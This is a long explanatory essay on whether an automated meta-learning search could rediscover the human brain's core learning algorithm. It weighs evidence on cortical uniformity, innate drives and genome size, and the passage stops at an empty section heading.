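# Could an Automated Search Discover the Human Learning Algorithm?

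## What the question means and how the argument runs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to learn and do the range of intellectual work that people can. Nobody is born able to do that work. A newborn knows no words and cannot count, yet may be practising medicine thirty years later. Medicine, money and writing are too recent for evolution to have built knowledge of them into the brain. People must therefore inherit some machinery for acquiring knowledge, and that machinery might be much simpler than the knowledge it yields.

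A learning algorithm is a procedure that changes a system's internal state in response to experience so that the system later performs better. Brains run one or several, and so do the programs that train neural networks. The obvious way to give a machine the human algorithm is for neuroscientists and engineers to work out how it operates and write it as code. A computer could instead try many candidate learning algorithms and keep whatever works. If such a search found the human algorithm or a near equivalent, nobody would need to understand intelligence first, and AGI might come sooner than we would expect from the current state of the theory.

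### Pac-Man at three levels

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives the example of an engineer who wants a computer to play the arcade game Pac-Man. She writes a program that lets a neural network play, checks the score, and repeatedly adjusts the network's numerical weights slightly in a direction that tends to raise it. She doesn't write any rules about ghosts. The result is a trained network, which researchers call a policy, that takes in the pixels on the screen and outputs moves.

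There are two algorithms here, a policy that plays the game and a learning program that edits the policy. Everything the policy encodes about when to run and when to chase is learned content, meaning the knowledge and skill that a learning algorithm produces. The learning program contains none of this content, and it would produce a different policy if it were run on another game.

Suppose the engineer finds her learning program too slow. She could write another program that generates variants of it, has each variant train a new network from scratch, and keeps the variants whose networks learned best. This is meta-learning, which means using an automated search or training process to produce or improve a learning algorithm. It has an outer loop, which searches over learning algorithms, and an inner loop, in which one candidate algorithm learns from its own experience. The outer loop's search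 space is the set of candidates it can express and try.

Grimmer, in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, puts the two loops into symbols. Let θ stand for the network's weights and L(θ) for how well a network with those weights performs, say its average Pac-Man score. A typical inner-loop rule is

θₙ₊₁ = θₙ + ηₙ P ∇L(θₙ)

where ∇L(θₙ) is the direction in which performance rises fastest, ηₙ is the size of the step, and P is a matrix that stretches some directions and shrinks others. Call this rule A. It starts from some initial weights θ₀ and runs for N steps. The outer loop then wipes the network, alters θ₀ and A, and begins again, aiming to raise a second score that belongs to the whole run. One candidate for that second score is the final performance, L(θ_N). Another is the sum of L(θₙ) over every step, which favours rules that learn quickly over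 rules that merely finish well. Grimmer likens the first to grading on a final exam and the second to grading on regular assignments.

Byrnes classifies searches by how much the outer loop can change. If it can only adjust the step sizes ηₙ, people still wrote the algorithm and can still read it, and he counts the result as human design with some automatic tuning. He reserves the label "outer as lead designer" for a search that determines what the inner algorithm fundamentally is. In his illustration, the search returns a system that looks ahead through a tree of possible moves and learns from its own internal rewards, and the programmers don't know that it does either. The argument about the human learning algorithm requires this second kind of search, because adjusting step sizes can't produce a kind of learning that nobody had thought of.

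### The genome as source code

It is tempting to carry all this over to biology by comparing the training of a neural network with evolution. Byrnes thinks that a different comparison fits better, and he sets it out in a short table:

| Human intelligence | Artificial intelligence |
|---|---|
| The human genome | The source code for training and running the Pac-Man agent |
| Learning within a lifetime | Training the agent |
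| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained agent |

On this mapping the months that a network spends in training correspond to a childhood. Evolution has no row at all, because in AI the engineers who write the code have taken its place. Put evolution back in and it becomes the outer loop, with each genome a candidate and each lifetime an inner-loop run. (Byrnes himself uses "outer" for whichever algorithm edits the other, so that in his Pac-Man example the learning program is the outer one.)

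Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, describes one turn of this outer loop. The animals of a generation together perform many billions of steps of learning. When they die, what they learned is lost, and differences in reproductive success slightly shift the balance of traits in the species. Natural selection can therefore keep an improvement only if it is encoded in the genome, either as better learning machinery or as a ready-made instinct. Human culture complicates this, since parents and teachers pass on some of what they know. Byrnes treats culture as part of the environment in which the brain's algorithm runs. He points out that early humans had a chicken-and-egg problem, because there was little use in sharing ideas until others listened, and little use in listening until others had ideas to share. Programmers do not face this problem because they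 can supply the ideas of an existing culture.

Grimmer makes the comparison with meta-learning exact, at least for a model. He derives that a Darwinian lineage moves like a noisy version of gradient ascent, the uphill stepping in the equation above, on the logarithm of fitness. He then assumes that every failed task in childhood carries some chance of death. Log-fitness then equals the sum of L(θₙ), where L now stands for the log-probability of surviving each moment, so selection favours the young who learn fast. The derivation gives a clear sense in which evolution is a meta-learner, but it leaves open what evolution learned. Grimmer says explicitly that the same process could favour a general-purpose learner or a set of specialised innate structures, depending on the shape of the fitness landscape, and he offers the framework as a neutral way to test one against the other.

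Some researchers are drawn to the idea mainly because the outer loop has succeeded once. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, calls Darwinian evolution an existence proof because an unintelligent process, given the right conditions, went from simple replicators to the human mind. This shows that a search can produce a general learner, but it gives little evidence about how often a search would succeed or what resources it would need.

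### Four premises and a conclusion

The argument has no canonical statement. The version below is reconstructed from parts that appear in blog posts and their comments.

1. The machinery with which people learn is separable from what they learn and from their instincts.
2. That machinery is simple.
3. A search over learning algorithms would converge on it.
4. The search is affordable.

Therefore AGI may arrive without any prior human understanding of intelligence, and perhaps early.

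The first premise limits the search to the core learning algorithm, the part of human innate machinery that makes open-ended learning possible. The brain also regulates the heart and makes people flinch from spiders, but a search for general intelligence doesn't need to rediscover those functions. In *New version of Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety*, Byrnes places learning algorithms in regions such as the cortex and specific evolved reflexes in regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, Cannell describes a stronger hypothesis, that nothing is innate except the machinery of learning and reward, a rough initial architecture and a small library of simple circuits. Neither view is settled neuroscience. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, where Byrnes works through the consequences of people discovering the algorithm, he explicitly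 assumes, for the sake of the exercise, that human intelligence has a "secret sauce" and that it looks like a learning algorithm.

"Simple" in the second premise means that the algorithm has a short description length, which is the number of bits in the shortest program, in a stated language, that specifies it. A simple algorithm in this sense may still be slow to run or hard to think of. The boldest estimate is from a pseudonymous blogger, lsusr (2021), in *[Prediction] We are in an Algorithmic Overhang, Part 2*, who suspects that the core learning algorithm would fit into a handful of scientific papers as long and as difficult as Einstein's of 1905. lsusr offers no proof and calls the estimate gut instinct. When asked under the earlier post, *[Prediction] We are in an Algorithmic Overhang*, how firmly to take its list of claims, lsusr answered "at least 10%". *Is there a simple algorithm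 for intelligence?*, an appendix to an online textbook on neural networks, argues more carefully that the complexity of what brains do is a poor reason for ruling out a simple explanation, because the variety of living things also looked hopelessly complicated until natural selection explained it. This removes an objection to the premise but gives little positive reason to believe it.

The argument depends most on the third premise, which takes its wording from a reader's reply to lsusr. lsusr had written that if the algorithm turned out too complicated for a handful of papers, nobody would build superintelligence before 2121. The reader, Jsevillamol, replied that even a complicated algorithm "might be an attractor", so that a meta-learning system well short of AGI might "stumble upon it". An attractor here is a solution that a search tends to reach from many starting points and under many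 objectives.

The reply claimed that simplicity might not be necessary. It would not be sufficient either, because short algorithms can be very hard to find by trial. A thousand bits is less than two lines of ordinary text, but there are about 10³⁰¹ different strings of that length, so a search that tests them blindly will never finish. An outer loop needs a series of partial or clumsy versions of the algorithm, each of which learns a little better than the last. Evolution evidently had such a series, but we can't tell from one success whether most searches would also find the algorithm or whether evolution took a lucky path that few would repeat.

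The fourth premise concerns money and time. An outer loop can evaluate a candidate only after letting it learn for a while, so the total computation is roughly the number of candidates multiplied by the computation needed for one inner run. That product could be enormous if a learner needs something like a human childhood to show how good it is. Clune concedes that natural evolution used "unfathomable amounts of computation", and he considers it an open scientific question how to abstract what made evolution work into something that computers could run in the coming years.

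If all four premises hold and the search is the lead designer in Byrnes's sense, the first half of the conclusion, that understanding need not come beforehand, follows almost directly. The claim that discovery would come "early" needs more support, because "early" means before researchers would have found the algorithm themselves. If they are already close, the search saves little or no time. Even lsusr, who expects people to find the algorithm, allows up to ten years between publishing the mathematics and running it at scale on silicon, and up to ten more before a start-up could afford to surpass the smartest person alive. A successful search might shorten the first interval, because it would already have run the algorithm in order to select it, though possibly in a very small version.

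Someone who rejects the argument also need not expect a long wait. Donald Hobson, another commenter under lsusr's post, wrote that evolution may have happened upon a needlessly complicated design. He noted that deep learning is fairly simple, and so is AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent that would need far more computing power than anyone has. If the brain's core turned out to be complicated, engineers could build something else.

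### Whether it is simple, and who finds it

This report involves two questions that people often answer together. The first is whether the algorithm behind general intelligence is simple or complex, and the second is whether people or an automated search will find it. Any answer to the first is consistent with any answer to the second.

| | People find it | A search finds it |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple** | Byrnes expects people to design something like the cortex's learning algorithm by ordinary engineering. | The four-premise argument has an outer loop reach a short algorithm before anyone understands it. |
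| **Complex** | Most machine-learning researchers, on Clune's description, are implicitly collecting building blocks for somebody to assemble later. | Clune himself thinks it more likely that general AI will come first from an algorithm that learns how to produce it. |

Two of these positions derive their answer to the second question from their answer to the first. Byrnes reasons that learning algorithms work by simple, general principles and take a lot of computation to run, so finding them is a job for people. Clune considers a list of several dozen components that a hand-built general AI might need, from convolution to causal reasoning. He doubts that any team could find the right version of each and fit them all together, so he turns to automation. These arguments tend to pair simplicity with human discovery and complexity with search. The four-premise argument instead pairs simplicity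 with search, so its defenders have to explain why people looking for the algorithm have so far failed to find it if it is simple enough for a search to find. They can fairly reply that a short idea need not be obvious. Natural selection, for example, takes only a paragraph to state, but naturalists didn't come up with it until the nineteenth century.

Different authors also use the word "simple" to describe different things. When Clune writes of a simple algorithm that produces general intelligence, he means the outer loop, modeled on Darwinian evolution. He expects it to produce a complex machine whose inner workings nobody understands. Somebody could agree with him that evolution is simple and still think the human learning algorithm is large and complicated.

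Human design and automated search overlap. People write the search's outer loop, choose its search space and decide what it rewards. Clune allows that researchers pursuing his programme may have to supply some components by hand, including the kinds of artificial neuron that the networks use. Byrnes, on the other side of the debate, finds it entirely plausible that automated searches will set some of the adjustable parameters in a human-designed AGI. A discovery could easily fall between the two, with people supplying a strong hint and a search finding the rest. How well people understood the result would then depend on how much they had supplied.

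## Which part of the brain's working is the learning algorithm

The argument's first premise is that people's learning machinery is separable from their knowledge and instincts. This resembles Alan Turing's 1950 comparison of a child's mind to a notebook with "rather little mechanism and lots of blank sheets". *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) quotes Turing's phrase and argues that infants know a good deal very early. If evolution built detailed knowledge into every region of the brain, a search for the learning algorithm would have no target much smaller than the brain itself.

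### A uniform cortex

The case for separation starts from the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, which handles much of perception, language and planning. The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that all its regions run a common algorithm, a hypothesis called cortical uniformity. It implies that one patch of cortex deals with sight and another with speech mainly because they receive different signals. Anyone who worked out how one patch operates would understand most of the rest. For this reason the question also comes up in debates about AI, and *How uniform is the neocortex?* (Zhu, 2020) lists it among the background variables for judging when AGI will arrive.

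Hardly anyone takes the claim literally. Byrnes (2026), in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 2. “Learning from scratch” in the brain*, grants that regions of cortex differ in thickness, cell shape, connections and number of layers, which mostly ranges from three to six. Jeff Hawkins, who did much to popularise Mountcastle's idea, replied to the same objection in an online discussion, *How homogeneous is the neocortex?*, that Mountcastle knew about the variations and that what matters is how much the regions share. For instance, the primary visual cortex of primates has extra layers, but other mammals can see without them, so Hawkins considers them refinements of a scheme that doesn't need them.

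Byrnes likewise regards the differences as settings of one algorithm, like an engineer's choice of a faster learning rate for one part of a network than for another. He points out that the older three-layered cortex blends gradually into the newer six-layered kind. He argues that two unrelated algorithms wouldn't do that, because there are no useful intermediate stages between, for example, a sorting program and a program that solves logic problems. The argument has some force, but he is inferring a computation from anatomy, and two pieces of tissue can look alike while doing different things.

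Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014) were much more skeptical in *The atoms of neural computation*. They wrote that neuroscientists had discussed a single repeated "canonical" circuit for nearly four decades without agreeing on whether it existed, either as anatomy or as function. They saw little evidence that such a uniform design could explain what the cortex does, even in simple mammals. Byrnes wrote a rebuttal, *Gary Marcus vs Cortical Uniformity* (2020), but later added a warning that it dates from early in his self-education and contains mistakes.

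Marblestone, one of the three sceptics, has a more graded view. In *A lightly-edited email conversation between Adam Marblestone*, he distinguishes three things that regions of cortex might share: the computation they perform, the rule by which they learn, and the interface through which they communicate. He finds a shared interface the most plausible, a shared learning rule less so, and a shared computation the least. The search argument is about the learning rule. Nobody has measured what the field as a whole believes. *Survey on cortical uniformity* went to 135 experts and received six replies.

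### A learner and its teacher

The first premise can hold without cortical uniformity. Byrnes bases his own account on a different idea, learning from scratch. A system that learns from scratch starts with outputs that are of no use to the organism and becomes useful only through experience. A neural network with random initial weights learns this way. Byrnes compares it to a new flash drive, which nobody can get useful information out of before putting some in.

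Even where the brain learns from scratch, the genome has to supply rules for changing connections between neurons, rules for producing an output at each moment, a large-scale wiring plan, and settings such as learning rates. Byrnes allows that all this might be complicated. He writes that the cortex could have 50,000 wildly different learning algorithms in 50,000 patches and still learn from scratch, though he doubts it is that varied. So the first premise could be true even if the second, that the machinery is simple, is false.

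He estimates that more than 90% of the human brain by volume learns from scratch, and he calls this part the Learning Subsystem. It consists of the cortex (including the hippocampus), the striatum beneath it, and the cerebellum at the back of the head. His earlier estimate was 96%, which included the thalamus and the pallidum. Nearly all the remainder is the hypothalamus and the brainstem, which form the core of what he calls the Steering Subsystem. These regions produce reflexes and drives, and they send rewards and error signals to the Learning Subsystem.

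The Steering Subsystem can also change with experience, but only in narrow ways. If a rat repeatedly runs dangerously short of salt, a circuit in its hypothalamus raises its baseline appetite for salt. Byrnes compares such changes to changes in the variables that store a player's health or inventory in a video game. A programmer decides in advance what each of these variables stands for, whereas nobody does this for the weights of a network in training.

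Byrnes's next post, *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, explains why a brain would need the division. Mice run away from a dark shape that expands overhead, since it is often a diving bird. The genome can't attach this reflex to neurons in the visual cortex, because which neurons come to represent dark shapes depends on what the individual mouse has learned. The brainstem therefore has a visual system of its own, the superior colliculus, which connects directly to the circuit for running away. On this account, a squirrel's cortex and a person's cortex could run much the same algorithm. The squirrel learns to bury nuts and the person learns to pursue social status because their brainstems reward different things.

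A single behaviour can involve both subsystems. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can detect a good song but doesn't specify how to sing one. The bird's learning algorithm works that out by trial and error. Every bird of the species might end up singing the song, and most people would call it innate, although each bird had to learn it. Evidence that a behaviour is innate in this everyday sense therefore doesn't show that it is built into the learning machinery.

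Cannell's *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* describes almost the same parts under other names. A utility function does the job of Byrnes's steering signals, and the rough initial architecture amounts to a prior, a starting bias towards some programs over others. Cannell expects the prior to be extremely small compared with what the machine learns, and he describes the adult human mind as 99.999% a product of culture, a figure better read as emphasis than as a measurement.

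### Ferrets, echoes and cell types

Cannell's main experimental evidence is a study of ferrets that Sharma and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2000. They redirected the nerve pathways from the animals' eyes so that visual signals arrived in the auditory cortex. Cells there developed the responses to edges at particular angles that are typical of visual cortex, and the region came to work as visual cortex, though not quite as well as the normal one. This counts against the idea that evolution filled the region with circuits made specifically for sound, which should have been of little use for anything else. Cannell suggests that the crude surgery may explain the shortfall, but some innate specialisation could explain it equally well. The experiment also exchanged one sense for another, so the regions for language or planning may still be less interchangeable.

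Blind people provide a version of the experiment without surgery. Some of them find their way by making clicks and listening for the echoes. In 2011, Thaler and colleagues examined echolocators with MRI and PET scans and found that they processed the echoes largely in what is normally visual cortex. Cannell also reports that people can learn to interpret signals delivered to the tongue, and that engineers have used this to build a device that gives blind people a primitive kind of sight. It seems unlikely that evolution prepared a circuit for either skill. Someone who believes in innate specialisation could still reply that the "visual" region is built for working out where things are, whichever sense the information comes from.

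Cannell also notes that many different learning algorithms develop cortex-like features when researchers train them on the right sensory data. If so, finding those features in the cortex doesn't show which algorithm produced them, or whether every region uses the same one. He therefore seems to go too far when he calls the shared features a computational proof that the cortex has one learning algorithm.

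More recent evidence comes from a 2023 study of the mouse brain by Fei Chen and colleagues, which Marblestone describes in an essay for the magazine Asterisk. The study found a disproportionate number of the distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, the midbrain and the brainstem. We would expect this from Byrnes's division, because a hardwired teacher needs many special-purpose circuits, whereas a learner needs only a generic scaffold and a rule for filling it in. The number of cell types is only a rough guide to where the innate information lies, since cells of one type can still have elaborate innate wiring. Marblestone describes the theory as "far from validated in its details".

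Byrnes finds another clue in granule cells. An adult cerebellum has about 50 billion of these tiny neurons, more than half of all the neurons in the brain. They appear to combine incoming signals in a great many ways, and the next stage can pick out the useful combinations. Byrnes thinks the mixing is random on a small scale, partly because the genome seems too small to specify every connection. If he is right, no later circuit could be innately wired to interpret the combinations, so the brain could use them only by learning. He cites the finding that genetically identical fruit flies differ in the wiring of comparable cells, but he isn't sure the same is true of vertebrates.

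### The case for built-in knowledge

Cannell sets his view against evolved modularity, which the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby made popular. In their picture, the mind is a collection of specialised programs, each evolved to solve a problem our ancestors faced, such as recognising faces, finding food, choosing a mate or watching for predators. Learning happens mostly inside these programs and fills in their details.

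A commenter under Cannell's essay summarised the evidence for this view. Different people, and even different species, use mostly the same parts of the brain for the same mental tasks. Damage to one region can take away one ability, such as recognising faces, and the patient may never fully recover it. Many mammals can do complicated things as soon as they are born. The commenter suspected that if the brain has a general learner at all, it is an inefficient fallback for when the specialised modules fail.

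Cannell replied that damaged hardware loses whatever software was on it, so both theories predict the effects of such an injury. The constant layout also fits both theories. If innate wiring always carries signals from the eyes to the back of the head, vision will develop there in everyone, whether or not that patch of cortex has anything visual built into it. Cannell considers the evidence from the ferrets, the echolocators and the tongue devices, taken together, to be decisive against evolved modularity in the cortex. It is strong evidence against the version he defines, in which each region depends on complex innate circuitry for its own task, but it does little to rule out a milder version in which regions start out with a useful bias toward their usual tasks.

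The evidence hardest to reconcile with learning from scratch appears in the comments under Byrnes's post, where a reader named Jan describes animals that had no visual experience because experimenters had sewn their eyelids shut. Neurons in their cortex still responded selectively to edges at particular angles, and the inputs from the two eyes were already arranged in orderly, separate areas. Jan adds that the connections between the layers of cortex are not random, and that evolution should have favored a head start in detecting edges, which have been around for as long as there have been eyes.

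A footnote to Byrnes's post contains a possible answer. Learning can begin before birth, and waves of spontaneous activity in the retina may serve as practice data for a cortex that has never received an image. The cortex could then learn about edges before the animal has seen any. But this answer makes the hypothesis harder to test, because a defender could attribute almost any ability found at birth to practice in the womb. Jan raises the related question of when the brain is in its starting state. His suggestions include when the first synapses form, at birth, and after college graduation. Growth and learning overlap, and Jan thinks where to draw the line between them is a matter of taste.

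Jan also doubted that any animal has time to learn everything from nothing, and gave convolutional networks as an example. These image-recognition networks concentrate on patterns among neighbouring pixels, and engineers adopted them because networks without that restriction learned images poorly. Byrnes replied that a convolutional network still learns from scratch, because its weights start out random. Its design makes some patterns easier to learn than others but doesn't contain any of them. The cortex could have a strong innate bias of the same sort, and if it does, a search would have to find that bias as well as the learning rule.

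Lake and colleagues focus on what infants understand, which they call "start-up software" and developmental psychologists often call core knowledge. Infants expect objects to be solid and to keep existing, and they understand that other people have goals and beliefs. This understanding makes later learning much faster. For example, a child who watches an expert play an unfamiliar video game can infer that the figure on the screen is trying to get some objects and avoid others, and so work out which ones are good without touching them.

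Lake and colleagues deliberately leave open whether infants are born with the software or learn it early, so theirs is not necessarily a case against separation. Their argument requires only that the software be in place before a child tackles harder tasks. Early learning is a serious possibility, since by Byrnes's count a three-month-old has already had four million waking seconds of experience. Marblestone describes a 2012 computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman that shows one way it could happen. The model begins with a crude detector for events in which one thing sets another in motion, and it labels whatever caused the motion as a probable hand. With a face detector and the assumption that eyes tend to look towards hands, it then learns to tell where people are looking. The model thus learns a concept that was not built in, starting from two simple innate cues, though real infants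 may do it differently.

If Byrnes's hypothesis is right, the brainstem and hypothalamus must produce any useful behaviour an animal hasn't had a chance to learn, including what competent newborns can do. This fits Blumberg and Adolph's (2023) claim that the human cortex has no control over the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and gains it slowly over the first year and beyond. Cannell adds evidence from experiments that removed animals' cortex. Rabbits depend on the cortex for movement much less than larger primates do, with cats and dogs in between. An animal that can run on its first day might therefore have an unusually capable brainstem and an ordinary cortex.

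Studies of newborn humans are hard to interpret. Two respected books state as fact that newborns imitate adults who stick out their tongues. Other researchers have found that flashing lights and bursts of music also make babies stick out their tongues, which suggests general excitement rather than imitation. The dispute has lasted for decades.

### How many algorithms there are

The brain wouldn't run a single algorithm even if the cortex were perfectly uniform, because the cortex works with other structures that have their own functions. The table lists Cannell's description of these functions alongside Byrnes's judgement of which structures learn from scratch.

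| Structure | Its job, according to Cannell | Does it learn from scratch, according to Byrnes? |
|---|---|---|
| Neocortex | General-purpose processing | Yes |
| Hippocampus | Something like a database, which stores compressed scenes and recalls them | Yes |
| Cerebellum | Further processing with a simpler design, mainly for movement | Yes |
| Basal ganglia | Choosing actions and routing information between regions | Mostly |
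| Amygdala | Estimating how good or bad things are | Yes |
| Thalamus | Relaying signals | Partly, as a component of the cortex's algorithm |

Marblestone makes the same point when asked whether the brain might have a small number of learning rules. He notes that Hawkins regards the hippocampus as merely the top layer of the cortex, but that neuroscientists haven't reached a consensus on this. There is also evidence that people use more than one learning method in a single kind of task. Lake and colleagues discuss findings that people combine slow reinforcement learning, which plans ahead using a model of the world, with a fast form that uses no model. The two sometimes compete for control and sometimes help each other.

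"One core", then, has to mean one arrangement of a few learners that work together. It is still reasonable to call this an "algorithm", since most computer programs consist of several routines. Some of the learners may be optional. Byrnes points out that people born without a cerebellum can live independently and hold down a job, so AGI could probably do without an equivalent. But a search would have to find more than an equivalent of the neocortex. Hawkins, as quoted by Byrnes, writes that the neocortex learns a model of the world that has no goals or values by itself. A learner without goals has no reason to do anything, including seek out the experiences it would learn most from.

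So a search would have to find some of the innate rewards along with the learner, or be given them, and the question is how many. In Asterisk, Marblestone argues that AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but have barely explored which signals should drive the learning. Survival and reproduction are useless as training signals because an animal would die or fail to find mates before it could learn from them. Evolution instead attached rewards to intermediate goals such as warmth, play, exploration and company. Byrnes's theory, as Marblestone presents it, has perhaps hundreds or thousands of separate steering signals. If general intelligence depended on all of them, separating the learner from the signals that train it would make the search only slightly easier.

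Byrnes thinks that learning depends on only a few drives and signals. His tentative list contains curiosity; a drive to pay attention to things like people, language and technology; and whatever signals help to set up the learner's own wiring. Curiosity matters most at the beginning. An experienced agent will look for new information because it has found that information is useful, but an agent that knows nothing hasn't yet found this out. Curiosity alone might also focus on the wrong things. Byrnes imagines a machine that discovers ever deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds and ignores people. The tendency of newborns to attend to faces and speech may prevent this in humans.

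He leaves social instincts off the list. He observes that high-functioning sociopaths, autistic people, people with schizophrenia and a patient with no amygdala all have general intelligence, though their social drives differ greatly. This is good evidence that no particular set of social feelings is essential, but weaker evidence that a learner could manage with only three or four drives, since all of these people have many other drives and grew up among parents and teachers who had the usual social ones.

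Songbirds show that a reward can depend on something learned. According to Marblestone, a young bird memorises the song of an older tutor and then practises thousands of times, while dopamine neurons respond to how near each note comes to the remembered one. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals. The bird's rewards come from comparing a sound with a memory, so a fixed list of good and bad things in the outside world couldn't generate them. If human rewards work similarly, parts of the system that produces them don't exist until learning has built them. Engineers may be able to avoid some of this by writing rewards themselves, as the engineer in the Pac-Man example did with the score. Byrnes expects that a detector for human speech, at least, would be trivial to build with existing tools.

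### What sets people apart from other apes

Chimpanzees also learn throughout their lives, but none has learned a skill like medicine. If humans can because they have a better learning algorithm, a search has to find something that evolution produced recently and only once. If humans have the same algorithm but a bigger brain or better teaching, the target is much older and our closest relatives have it too.

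Pope argues that human abilities became so broad because teaching gave each generation a larger and better body of "training data" than the last, not because of a small change in the design of the brain. If a brain makes just two learning updates per second and a generation lasts 20 years, one person makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time that natural selection takes to make one. If culture preserves even one part in 10,000 of what people learn, it accumulates knowledge about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution does.

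The calculation assumes that one update in a brain is worth at least as much as one step of evolution. Pope thinks it is probably worth more, but the two are so unlike that the ratio can only be illustrative. He also writes that ancestral brains improved steadily in size, efficiency or both, but that this mattered little until culture allowed knowledge to build up.

Pope's account explains why progress was so rapid once culture had begun to accumulate. It does less to explain why this happened in our lineage and not among chimpanzees, which also live in groups and could learn from each other. Culture is useful only to a brain that can absorb it, so something about the human brain must have made that possible. Figures from Byrnes suggest it may have been the enlargement of the telencephalon, which roughly corresponds to the cortex and striatum. The telencephalon takes up 22% of a frog's brain,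 45% of a crocodile's, 79% of a chimpanzee's and 87% of a human's. A human brain is also about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. Byrnes infers that flexible intelligence requires a greatly enlarged Learning Subsystem. A trend across a handful of species can't prove that enlargement was enough, but it could have brought our ancestors to the point where the process Pope describes began to drive progress.

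A change in the Steering Subsystem might also have contributed. If human newborns are more strongly drawn to speech than newborn apes are, they would learn far more from the same conversation even with an identical cortex. Size, drives and culture could together account for the difference without any new learning algorithm. They don't rule one out, and the gains in efficiency that Pope allows for might well have been improvements to the algorithm. But if there was no new algorithm, a search could find the human one in a small system that seemed no cleverer than an ape, and nobody would recognise it until someone enlarged and educated the system.

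### What the first premise can claim

When Jan asked what it means for a brain to start from scratch, Byrnes proposed a test that doesn't depend on choosing a starting moment. He asked whether a future program that does all the useful things the neocortex does, for the same reasons, could be one that learns from scratch. Jan agreed that it could, and he didn't think that what evolution had put into the cortex was strictly necessary. He expected the program to take a different and perhaps longer route, since it would lack the shortcuts that evolution provided, and to lack some quirks of the human cortex that probably don't matter.

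The first premise is plausible if the core learning algorithm is roughly a small group of cooperating learners, the plan that connects them, and enough drives to start them off in a useful direction. Most of the hypothalamus and brainstem could be left out. Human infants may well be born with useful structure in the cortex, as the animals with closed eyelids suggest, but the premise can still hold if extra training could replace that structure. Nobody has built such a program, so Byrnes and Jan share an expectation rather than a tested result, and it could prove wrong if replacing what evolution provides takes more training than is feasible.

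## How simple the human learning algorithm could be

The argument's second premise is that the core learning algorithm is simple. "Simple" can mean that an algorithm is short to write down, easy to understand, or easy to find, and something that is simple in one of these senses is often not simple in another. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off depending on how many of their neighbours are on. Its rules fit into a paragraph, but there is no general method for determining whether a given pattern will eventually die out. A telephone directory is very long, but anyone can understand it. The wheeled suitcase is easy to describe and understand, but travellers carried their luggage for generations before anyone sold one.

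Most of the evidence about the human algorithm concerns its length, although a search also needs it to be easy to find.

### Measuring length in bits

Description length has an exact definition, which mathematicians call Kolmogorov complexity. Shane Legg states it for sequences of symbols in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006):

K(ω) = min { |q| : U(q) = ω }

Here ω is the sequence, U is a universal computer (one that can run any program), q is a program, and |q| is the program's length in bits. A million zeros have a very low K because a one-line program can print them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a K of about a million, because no program much shorter than the list of results would print it. The same measure applies to algorithms.

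The length of the human learning algorithm, written as a program, depends on the programming language. A program written in one language can run in another if an interpreter is added, so the shortest versions in the two languages differ by at most the length of the interpreter. That difference hardly matters for a very long program, but it can matter a great deal for a short one, since an interpreter might take 50,000 bits and the algorithm only 1,000. Gradient descent, for example, takes about a line of code in a machine-learning library that already has a command for computing gradients, and far more on a bare processor. An estimate of the human algorithm's length in bits therefore means little without a specified language.

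No general procedure can compute K, but the length of any working program is an upper limit on it. The genome is one such program for human intelligence.

### What fits in a genome

DNA has four letters, so each base pair carries at most two bits. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, so it holds at most 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. Most people inherit two slightly different copies, but the second adds little. *Is your brain more complicated than your fridge?* (2022), a blog post on this calculation, estimates that one person's genome differs from a standard reference by about 4 megabytes. The 775 megabytes also encode the rest of the body, including the liver, the bones and the immune system.

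Much of the genome probably does nothing useful. The blog post cites an estimate by Graur and colleagues that, besides the small part that codes for proteins, another 3 to 13% has changed unusually slowly during evolution, which suggests that mutations there are harmful. If 15% of the genome matters, the limit falls to about 115 megabytes. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil estimated that lossless compression would shrink the genome to about 50 megabytes, because so much of it is repetitive. We can't simply apply both reductions, since much of the repetitive DNA also seems to do nothing.

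These numbers are tiny compared with the information needed to describe the brain's wiring. *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (Zador, 2019) estimates that the brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections. Identifying the target of each connection among 10¹¹ neurons takes about 37 bits, so listing every connection would take about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits.

| Quantity | Approximate size in bits |
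|---|---|
| A list of every connection in the brain (Zador) | 3,700,000 billion |
| The whole genome, uncompressed | 6.2 billion |
| 15% of the genome | 0.9 billion |
| The whole genome, compressed (Kurzweil) | 0.4 billion |
| The DNA differences between humans and chimpanzees (Nielsen) | 0.25 billion |

The list of connections is about 600,000 times too long to fit in the genome, so the genome can't specify the brain connection by connection. This ratio doesn't measure how much more an adult knows than the genome contains, because many connections may be redundant or random, and naming a connection's target takes 37 bits whether or not anything depends on which neuron it is.

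The last row of the table comes from Michael Nielsen's *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?* Human and chimpanzee DNA differ at about 125 million base pairs. Nielsen assumes for the sake of argument that half of this difference concerns the brain, and he converts that half into English at one bit per letter, which gives about 25 million words, or 30 King James Bibles. He guesses that the most interesting principles of human thought lie in this part of the genome, though he acknowledges that most of it could be minor tuning. If people outdo apes because of larger brains, different drives and culture, the learning algorithm is mostly in the DNA that the two species share, and the difference between them is weak evidence of its length.

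The genome's size rules out an algorithm made of trillions of separate, arbitrary details, but it doesn't come close to establishing lsusr's guess that the algorithm would fit in a handful of scientific papers. Five 30-page papers, with 3,000 letters to a page, hold about 450,000 bits at Nielsen's rate of one bit per letter. Even the reduced limit of 115 megabytes is about 2,000 times larger. Nielsen hopes for a simple algorithm and recommends that researchers act as though one exists, but he doesn't believe anyone will ever find a program of under a thousand lines that produces intelligence.

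### The genomic bottleneck

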